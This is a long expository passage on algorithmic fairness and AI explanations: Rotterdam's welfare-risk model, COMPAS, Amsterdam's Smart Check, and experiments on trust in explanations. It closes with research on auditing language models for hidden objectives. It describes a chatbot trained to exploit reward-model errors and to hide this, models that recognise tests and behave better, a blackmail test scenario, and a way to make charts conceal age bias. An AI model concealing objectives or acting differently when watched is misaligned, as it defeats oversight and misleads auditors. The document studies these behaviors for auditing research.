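Rotterdam accepted the overall findings of bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed which inputs the model used four times before suspending it in 2021, and it came to regard the language inputs as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The code included a script to check whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status. The city said it had never run the script but had run similar tests, which found that some groups were over-represented. So by the time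 it suspended the model, the city had evidence unavailable to outsiders that counted against Moti's statement.

The city planned a replacement model that people could read directly. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)* (2023) says the new model would learn only from people the city had selected at random, to avoid inheriting bias from other selection methods. The city gave up the project because it could not rule out bias, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

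The same entry, last edited in July 2024, says the algorithm did not process information that could directly lead to discrimination, "such as nationality, age or health status". If this describes the model Lighthouse tested, it is wrong about the most influential input. Other entries may be no better, since Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that register entries are incomplete.

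### What the model file could not settle

The model learned from past investigations, but outsiders could not tell from the model file whether the people investigated were representative of welfare recipients. About half of the people in the training data had broken the rules, compared with about 21% of those the city had picked at random. The city had chosen many of the others because of anonymous tips or because it was checking a whole category of people, such as all men in one postcode.

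Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women break the rules. If the city checks men at random but checks only women whom neighbors have reported, it might find violations by 20% of the men and 40% of the women it checks. A model trained on these results would treat women as twice as risky. The reporters could not tell whether this had happened in Rotterdam, because they did not know how the city had selected each person or what it had found. The training data also contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The city's label for a violation did not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud.

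The file also contains nothing about how officials used the ranking. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter to the city council, says the model only selected people for a periodic interview, not for a fraud investigation. The city's data protection assessment adds that the interviewer did not know how a person had been selected. Lighthouse reports that some cases led to home visits in which investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

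Sara's position shows why these practices matter. She has 1,283 people above her on the simulated list, so in a year with 1,000 investigations she would not be investigated unless officials skipped enough people they had checked recently. According to Gemeente.nu's *CPB* (2026), the Dutch planning bureau CPB has recommended judging the whole process, including the human decisions, rather than just the algorithm.

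The evidence on whether the ranking beat chance came from the city's documents. An internal evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If accuracy here means the share of checks that find a violation, 1,000 checks would find about 315 violations instead of 210. But Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the city's performance graph for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing". Both may be fair, because a ranking that is poor overall can still be somewhat useful among the people it scores highest. The city refused to release results by group, so the reporters could not check whether women and men with the same score broke the rules equally often.

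Even when an input's effect is well understood, whether a city should use it is a question of values. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) sets out an independent committee's advice on which inputs a city should use. The committee rejected gender, neighborhood, low literacy and number of children but accepted age, the input with the largest effect in Rotterdam. It also judged Rotterdam's type of model too complex to explain adequately to the people selected.

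### COMPAS: outcomes without the model

In 2016, the news organization ProPublica had the opposite problem when it investigated COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether American defendants will reoffend. It had defendants' scores and records of who reoffended, but not the model. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled high risk. Lighthouse could not calculate such error rates for Rotterdam.

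ProPublica could not change a defendant's details and rerun the score, so researchers continued to dispute which factors COMPAS used. ProPublica's statistical analysis suggested that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal record. Cynthia Rudin objected that the analysis assumed too simple a relationship between age and the score, and that the apparent effect of race might disappear if that relationship were modeled better. A researcher with access to COMPAS itself could have settled this by changing one input at a time.

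### Smart Check: a readable model that failed its pilot

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The model was of a type designed to be understandable, and its 15 inputs did not include gender or ethnicity. The city willingly gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documents.

Amsterdam first tested the model on past applications. It wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens. The developers then changed how much weight different past cases had in training, and most of the gap disappeared.

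In a live pilot in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly selected Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Being able to read the model had not allowed anyone to predict how it would treat this new group of applicants. Lighthouse also found that investigations increased while their success rate barely changed. The city's own evaluation, summarized on openresearch.amsterdam, however, found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The city shelved the model in November 2023.

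### What access gave, and what it cost

Access to Rotterdam's model let the reporters choose the questions. European law gives people some right to an explanation, but a letter explaining Sara's result by her finances could have been true and still left out gender, as Bob's letter to Alice did. The reporters could change Sara's gender and see whether her risk score changed. This required only black-box access, unlike audits of language models that also examine activations. The code showed things that queries could not, such as the bias test that the city had never run.

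The project took two years and needed data scientists, six months of work with WIRED, and ten outside reviewers. Rotterdam had stopped using the model before the results appeared, and because the city retrained it every year, the findings apply directly only to the version from 2020 and 2021. Few other outsiders can expect the same access to a model. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes American agencies that refused to release even the results of validation tests on a fraud detection system, calling them proprietary or confidential.

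Part of the burden fell on the 12,707 people whose records Rotterdam leaked, who had not agreed to take part. Amsterdam instead ran Lighthouse's tests on its own computers and returned only totals. This protected applicants, but Lighthouse had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

For Rotterdam, Lighthouse also created artificial records that resembled the real ones, so others could repeat the tests without using anyone's private data. They were an imperfect substitute, because the model marked men as high risk slightly more often than women in the artificial data, the reverse of the real data. Changing only gender still gave women higher scores in both datasets.

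## How people read explanations: experiments with data scientists and lay users

Lighthouse's reporters could run Rotterdam's model and check for themselves how it worked, but most people who receive an explanation can only read it. Even an explanation that would look different if a claim were false does little to protect readers from false claims if they would accept either version. Researchers have run experiments on how professionals and the general public read explanations.

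### Data scientists and scrambled charts

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) reports the main experiment on professionals. Data scientists examined a model that used US census data from 1994 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age.

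Each participant used one of two standard tools, SHAP or a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM is a readable type of model that adds up a separate curve for each input, so software can draw each curve as a chart.

In the first stage, 11 data scientists at a large technology company explored the model and answered questions that pointed towards six problems. The researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding a problem, but participants found only 2.5 of the six on average. Four noticed the problem with age 38. Another participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

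The second stage was a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. The researchers showed 100 of them the correct charts. The other 97 saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important and vice versa.

People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But the groups did not differ significantly in how reasonable they considered the explanations, how often they voiced suspicions, or how ready they thought the model was for use. Across the whole survey, 18.3% rated the model's readiness low and 14.2% were neutral. The other respondents, about two-thirds, rated it ready, although even those with correct charts were looking at a model trained on faulty data.

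Participants gave several reasons for trusting what they saw:

- The model's performance figures looked good to them, and they relied on their experience with such figures.
- The charts were clear, and some participants took this as a sign that the model was sound.
- They could make up a story that fitted the charts. One person with scrambled charts wrote that the link between high income and being educated, married and white "makes actual sense".
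- The tools were popular and free to download. One participant in the first stage said that a public tool "must be doing something right".

Few participants could explain what the score on a chart's axis meant. No more than 5.6% described it accurately for any type of chart, and about half did not understand it at all. Participants who read the charts more accurately or had more experience tended to give the model lower ratings. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and had less confidence in the model when the charts were scrambled.

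The survey had no group without charts, so it cannot show that explanations made people trust the model more. Participants also had nothing at stake and could not run tests of their own. But if a company's data scientists rate a model about equally ready whether its charts are right or scrambled, their approval is weak evidence that the charts are right.

### A readable model and an overpriced apartment

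*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether readable models, which Cynthia Rudin recommends, help people notice a model's mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model.

All participants saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions. Only some saw the formula behind the predictions, while the others saw the model as a black box. The shorter version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

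People who saw the short formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which makes the prediction much too high. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the formula corrected the price less than people who did not, even though they could have used it to work this out. The test statistics imply a modest effect, between about 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations.

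In the remaining experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the researchers found no such difference. The difference also essentially disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked how unusual the apartment was. The warning result fits this account, but the researchers did not measure attention directly.

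The researchers had used the formula to choose the apartment, because its large weight on bathrooms showed them where the model would fail. Rudin's argument is therefore stronger for auditors than for busy users, since a readable model helped people who were looking for a failure but hindered those who only wanted a price.

### Explanations with nothing in them

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested explanations that contain no information. They asked 30 people to use a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, but the app recommended a salad for lunch.

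The app gave ten people no explanations, ten people real ones, and the other ten empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

| Explanation | Chose the salad | Agreed that they trusted the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Empty | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Real | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The groups were very small. If empty explanations had no effect on the choice of meal, a gap as large as the one between zero and four would still occur about 9% of the time. The gap in stated trust is harder to attribute to chance. Langer and colleagues also found a similar result in an older experiment, where they asked people at a photocopier to let someone go first. For a small request, 60% agreed when they heard no reason, 93% when the reason was only "because I have to make copies", and 94% when the person claimed to be in a rush.

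Other experiments show that people do not accept every explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants were less likely to follow the AI if they received a bogus explanation, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked. They tended to follow their own intuition. People may be harder to sway about songs than about calories.

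Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. People judged the system partly by whether its explanations made sense to them, regardless of how often they had seen it get the answer right. A provider could therefore lose trust by faithfully explaining an accurate model that works in an unfamiliar way.

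### A maze with the route drawn in

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's recommendation.

In their example, an AI says there is a path through a large maze from the entrance to the exit. If it says nothing more, a person has to trust it or search the maze, which may mean trying many dead ends. If the AI also draws its route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. If it doesn't, the answer is right, however the AI found it. If it does, that route fails, although another may exist.

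A single route cannot answer every question about a maze. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI picks the second as the nearest. A route to the second exit shows that it can be reached, but does not show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

Claims about how a system decides are usually closer to this harder question. "Income was the main reason" compares income with every other input, and "this model does not use ethnicity" is a claim about every applicant. A refusal letter also doesn't let the applicant trace how the system reached its decision.

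Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments to see when a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer. It also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three it did so even when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known.

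One of the five successes was a set of maze experiments reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Across five studies, 731 people tried to pick a maze's true exit from four options, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

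| What the researchers varied | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Drawn route or answer only (340 people) | Lower with the route in the largest mazes, no clear difference in small and medium ones |
| Drawn route or written directions such as "left, up, right" (340 people) | Higher with written directions, which did no better than the answer alone |
| A new color for the route after it crossed a wall (15 people) | Fell to zero |
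| A bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent for each correct maze (114 people) | Lower with the larger bonus |

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. The drawn route saves little effort in a small maze, which is easy anyway, but a lot in a large one. This could also explain the data scientists' behavior, since checking a SHAP chart properly takes further analysis and nobody rewarded them for doing it.

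Whenever the AI was wrong about a maze, the researchers drew its route through a wall, so anyone who looked carefully could see the mistake. Real explanations often lack such a visible fault. A lender that wanted to hide something would choose an explanation without one, as Bob did with Alice.

Fok and Weld also focus on whether an answer is right rather than how the system reached it. They say faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision, and they exclude audits from their argument. For an outside party, the closest equivalent to a drawn route would be something like the list of other people's scores that the Vienna court's expert wanted for CK.

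### Explanations written by language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, but these often argue that the answer is right without describing how the model arrived at it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such reasons on 308 people. The participants answered difficult two-choice questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. The researchers showed them responses prepared with AI systems from mid-2024, and half of the answers in these responses were wrong.

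The last column of the table gives participants' overall accuracy, calculated from the other two.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources made them more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong, as a useful aid should. None of the accuracy figures is impressive, since guessing would give 50%, but the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

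The sources helped partly because some people used them, though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. People who open links may be more careful in general, so the links may not account for the whole gap.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it did not. Readers can spot a contradiction without outside help. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, and a model that writes more consistently would give readers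 fewer such warnings.

Newer experiments have looked at the reasoning that some models write before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who could not check the answer. Both the reasoning and explanations written after the answer made them more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that people who see the AI's reasoning make less use of knowledge that they have and the AI lacks.

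*Seeing the Reasoning*, an online study in which 68 people checked facts, had more encouraging results. Correct reasoning increased people's trust and their use of the AI's advice, so they could to some extent tell good reasoning from bad. However, wording that expressed certainty had the same effect, and a model can add such wording to any answer. Showing the reasoning immediately, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference.

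Paying people to be careful may help less with language models than it did with mazes. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that got most of the questions wrong. Payment raised participants' accuracy from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% that people achieved without AI. The experiment tested AI advice in general rather than explanations, but it suggests that rewards help little when checking is hard.

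### Boards, regulators and the flat line

In a 2026 article for the Wharton School, Huang, an actuarial researcher, and Hooker, a statistician, raise the same worry about institutions. They warn that boards, executives and regulators take reassuring charts as evidence that an AI system is fair and well governed.

Their example is the partial dependence plot, a common chart in insurance. To show the effect of a driver's age, software gives every customer in the data the same age, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for each age:

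PD(a) = (1/n) × Σ f(a, zᵢ)

Here f is the model's prediction, a is the age being tested, and zᵢ stands for everything else about customer i. The sum runs over all n customers.

A hypothetical insurer shows how this can mislead. Half of its customers are 20 years old with two years of driving experience, and the other half are 60 with 40 years. The original model sets prices by age alone. The insurer then changes only the price for one impossible combination of age and driving experience.

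| | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Age 20, 2 years' experience | $900 | $900 |
| Age 60, 40 years' experience | $500 | $500 |
| Age 20, 40 years' experience (impossible) | $900 | $100 |
| Age 60, 2 years' experience (rare) | $500 | $500 |
| Height of the plot at age 20 | $900 | $500 |
| Height of the plot at age 60 | $500 | $500 |

Every real customer pays the same under the altered model as before, but its plot is a flat line at $500, so age appears to make no difference.

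In a 2025 study, Xin, Hooker and Huang altered a model of insurance claims so that the plot explaining it looked neutral on age, while its predictions for real policyholders stayed largely the same. The study shows that a determined provider could do this, but it doesn't measure how many do. Huang and Hooker also say that explainability tools can mislead even when nobody intends it, but their example involves a deliberate change to the model.

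They offer no data for the claim about boards and regulators, such as a survey of directors or a case in which a regulator approved a model because of a plot. The nearest evidence is from Kaur and colleagues, some of whose participants said they would use the charts, and the stories they had built around them, to convince a customer that the model was ready. That shows how a misread chart might reach a decision-maker, but not how the decision-maker would respond. The US bank regulators' April 2026 guidance is more cautious than the warning implies, since it treats interpretability measures as only one possible check.

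Huang and Hooker recommend comparing the model's outputs for real groups of customers, such as different age bands. For the invented insurer, this would show that 20-year-olds pay $900 and 60-year-olds pay $500. The insurer could reply that driving experience explains the difference. A regulator able to query the model could test that reply by requesting the price for a 60-year-old with two years' experience. The price would be $500, which is $400 less than a 20-year-old with the same experience pays.

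## Language models with a planted objective: testing whether auditors can find it

Blattner and colleagues could not say whether a tool had found the real reasons for a refused loan, because nobody knew them. Kaur and colleagues avoided this problem by planting faults in a dataset and counting how many of them data scientists noticed. AI safety researchers similarly train a language model to pursue a hidden objective and ask auditors to find it. Because the researchers know the objective, they can score the auditors and their tools.

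This section concerns a developer's claim that its model has no hidden objective. Researchers can plant objectives in models and measure how often audits find them. The more often audits find planted objectives, the more strongly an audit that finds nothing supports the developer's claim.

### The auditing game

In March 2025, Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues. They trained a model with a hidden objective, and other researchers who did not know the objective tried to find it.

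When developers train a chatbot, a second model, called the reward model, scores its answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score highly. Reward models make mistakes, so a bad answer can get a high score. The objective planted in Marks and colleagues' chatbot was to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, whether or not this helped the user.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reuses this chatbot and describes its training. The chatbot first learned from invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, but others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the chatbot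 to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor who asked for an omelette recipe might get one with chocolate in it, but would still have to work out why the chatbot had included it.

Auditors succeeded in this earlier work, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their success depended crucially on access to the training data. Nanda and colleagues (2025), writing for Google DeepMind's interpretability team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, similarly point out that the auditors had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search" (searching by meaning instead of exact words). They still think the game taught researchers something about how to identify hidden goals.

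The game is therefore good evidence that people with the training data can find an objective described there in plain language. It is much weaker evidence for tools that examine activations, because the auditors might have found the objective by searching the data alone.

### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known tool of this kind is the sparse autoencoder. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, it rests on the assumption that a network stores at least some concepts as directions in its activations, and that these directions can overlap. A single number in an activation may then contribute to many concepts, which makes the raw numbers hard to read. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts by rewriting each activation h as a weighted sum:

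h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction from the autoencoder's learned dictionary, and each f is that direction's strength in this activation. Training makes the sum close to h while keeping almost all the strengths at zero.

Suppose an activation is (4, 6, 2), and the dictionary includes the directions (2, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The autoencoder can write the activation as 2 × (2, 3, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 2). To find out what the directions mean, a person or another model looks at the texts in which each is strongest. One might stand for recipes and the other for chocolate.

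Bricken and colleagues later had AI agents play the auditing game with a sparse autoencoder. The agents succeeded when the autoencoder's training text included the invented Oxford documents and failed when it did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that sparse autoencoders may work partly as a complicated way of searching for incriminating text. If so, they would be less useful for finding a fault that no document describes, or for an outside auditor who has no training data.

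### Turning an activation into text and back

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, introduced the natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences. The opening section's example of a tool reporting that a model was deciding to soften bad news came from research on this method. It uses two additional models, both made from copies of the model under study:

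1. The model under study reads a text, and software records its activation at one layer and one token (a word or part of a word).
2. The activation verbalizer receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The activation reconstructor reads only the description and produces a new list of numbers.
4. Training compares the new numbers with the original activation. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error, and makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

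The error is the average squared distance between the original activation h and the activation rebuilt from the description z:

error = E‖h − R(z)‖²

R is the reconstructor. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained. They calculate it by dividing the autoencoder's error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtracting the result from 1. If the autoencoder's error was 0.15 and guessing the average gave an error of 0.50, the fraction would be 0.70. The autoencoders in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

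An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained it on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read each text. This training alone explained 30% to 40% of the variance. The descriptions thus began as imitations of another model's guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

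### Why a small error does not make the description true

The training rewards descriptions from which the activation can be rebuilt, whether or not they are true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "the user is French" whenever an activation represented a cooking recipe, and the reconstructor learned to turn that phrase back into the activation. The reconstruction error would be small even though every description was false.

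Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes of this kind by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. If the exact wording carried a code, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction, but they reduced its quality only slightly. Paraphrasing would not expose the imaginary code above, however, because a reworded "the user is from France" keeps the same false meaning. In the researchers' early experiments without the preparatory training, some descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

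False details are a more common problem. A description can combine a true general theme, which accounts for most of the reconstruction, with an invented detail that contributes little. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, a source the text didn't mention. The verbalizer might also infer something plausible that the activation does not contain.

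The researchers measured false claims by comparing the verbalizer's descriptions with the texts the model had read. The verbalizer made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstruction error fell. Claims were more often true when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighboring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too unreliable to show whether an individual claim was true.

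These checks work because a researcher can read the text. Researchers have nothing comparable to read when a description says that the model suspects a trap. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, a separate study, avoids calling even implausible descriptions false. If the tool describes a baking recipe as being about dogs, that is unlikely to be a true account of the computation, but nobody can rule it out.

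### Results on the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the tool on Marks and colleagues' chatbot. The auditors were AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. An agent won if its report established that the chatbot had knowledge of the reward models' errors as a documented phenomenon. Listing odd habits, such as adding chocolate, was not enough. This time, the researchers left the Oxford documents out of the training text for both kinds of autoencoder.

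| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the tools |
|---|---|
| None | Agents with a natural language autoencoder sometimes won, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved |
| Only the text from the first stage of training, including the Oxford documents | Search alone did well, and the natural language autoencoder added nothing |
| All training data | The natural language autoencoder raised the success rate |

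Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of these conditions. They showed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward model errors that connected those habits.

Having more data made the agents' search less effective. Agents with all the training data mostly looked in the later material, apparently because they expected misbehavior to come from there. Agents with only the earlier text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

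The website Noqta reports that agents with natural language autoencoders found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the baselines. That is a large relative improvement, but it would make a clean audit very weak evidence. Suppose an agent finds a hidden objective 15% of the time when there is one and never reports one that isn't there. Someone who starts with even odds that a model has a hidden objective should lower that to about 46% after a report that finds nothing:

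P(hidden objective | nothing found) = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

Twenty such reports would lower it to about 4% if the runs were independent, but the same agent with the same tool may miss the same thing every time.

The agents also had advantages they would not have in a real audit. Their instructions were to find the root cause of the model's misalignment, so they knew there was one. The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had already located a representation of reward model errors. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned specific habits but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know what to look for could easily have picked the wrong layer.

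Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric adapted from Bricken and colleagues. The researchers added a clause crediting evidence from inside the model, which the old rubric undervalued. The addition is reasonable, but it favors the kind of evidence their new tool provides. They adjusted the rubric until the grades it produced matched their own for 22 reports, then kept it fixed.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

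The natural language autoencoder's most important use so far has been to check whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, a question with no known right answer. Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it behaves well. If the model recognizes a test and behaves better because of it, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Outside evaluators have the same problem.

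Nanda and colleagues describe part of Anthropic's audit of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior in existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Anthropic's researchers computed a direction in the activations that represented being in a test and subtracted it while the model was running, a technique known as steering. The rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues consider this a success for interpretability, but note that the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehavior, so that changing it caused some of the misbehavior. They think this is unlikely here.

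Models sometimes write that they suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for suspicion that Claude Opus 4.6 did not write down. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The model declined and gave reasons that did not mention a test, but one description of its activations read, "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

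To measure this more widely, the researchers generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test if at least one description indicated it. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model's written output never mentioned being tested. In real coding sessions, the tool flagged two of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. According to Noqta, it flagged about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and under 1% of ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share.

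The percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. Since one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, a false alarm in one description per thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. The rule can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model's output openly showed, because the 50 tokens often fell outside the short passage containing the suspicion.

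Nobody can directly observe whether a model "believes" it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected when they varied the circumstances.

The tool found more awareness of being tested in tests than in real use. This is expected if it detected the model's suspicion, but test questions also look different from ordinary requests, so a description that names a benchmark might only reflect the style of the question.

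The researchers steered the model by adding to its activations, or subtracting from them, a direction computed from two prompts, one of which said the model was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it. The rise might show only that the tool can detect what the researchers inserted. The fall is more informative because it suggests the tool had been picking up something similar in the unaltered activations.

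Another model rewrote the questions from 11 evaluations to sound more natural. For example, it turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in a lab. The measure stayed the same or fell on every evaluation, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Together, these checks make it likely that the tool detects something related to the model's suspicion that it is being tested. They do not show how strong the suspicion is, or that it caused the model to behave well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a figure of 20% does not mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time, and they recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

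They also acknowledge that asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation might work. They prefer their tool because a question could prompt the model to draw a conclusion it had not reached before, and because a deceptive model might lie. Both are good reasons to want another method, but their tool takes more resources, and only a direct comparison would show how much it adds.

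Developers may also create test awareness by accident. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter on safety research, reports a finding that training data describing how evaluations work can raise models' scores on safety benchmarks.

### Later benchmarks and single neurons

An earlier issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* argues that when researchers test a tool on only a few handmade models, they can't tell whether it works in general or only suits the way those models were built. AuditBench, which Anthropic released in March 2026, addresses this with 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviors. Using more models makes a tool less likely to do well because of a quirk in one of them, but researchers still chose which behaviors to implant.

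*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) offers auditors a new method. The auditor gives a model a little extra training on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers, allowing only a limited number of its parameters to change. In controlled tests, this brought out hidden behaviors even when the auditor did not know what triggered them and the training had little to do with those behaviors. The paper leaves a comparison with other auditing methods to future work.

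The other project studies neurons, the individual units inside a network. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting them, partly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire also found that neurons are easier to describe and predict than researchers had assumed.

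*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a model that had received extra training with the same neuron in the original model. The differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. Using neurons requires no dictionary or labeled examples, so success can't be due to the contents of a tool's own training text. But the comparison requires the original model, which a developer might not give an outside auditor. Neurons were also usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

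### Should practical results decide?

Nanda and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether they help with practical tasks, and should try the simplest methods first. They hold this view partly because their own work on sparse autoencoders disappointed them. For much of 2024 they measured progress by how closely the autoencoders reproduced activations, but could not tell what a given improvement in that measure allowed anyone to do. The autoencoders often did poorly on actual tasks. For instance, the researchers had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to cope better with unfamiliar data, but these mostly did not.

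The same criticism applies to a natural language autoencoder that explains 70% of the variance, since that figure doesn't measure whether the autoencoder's descriptions will help an auditor. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an auditing benchmark, which is close to the kind of test that Nanda and colleagues recommend.

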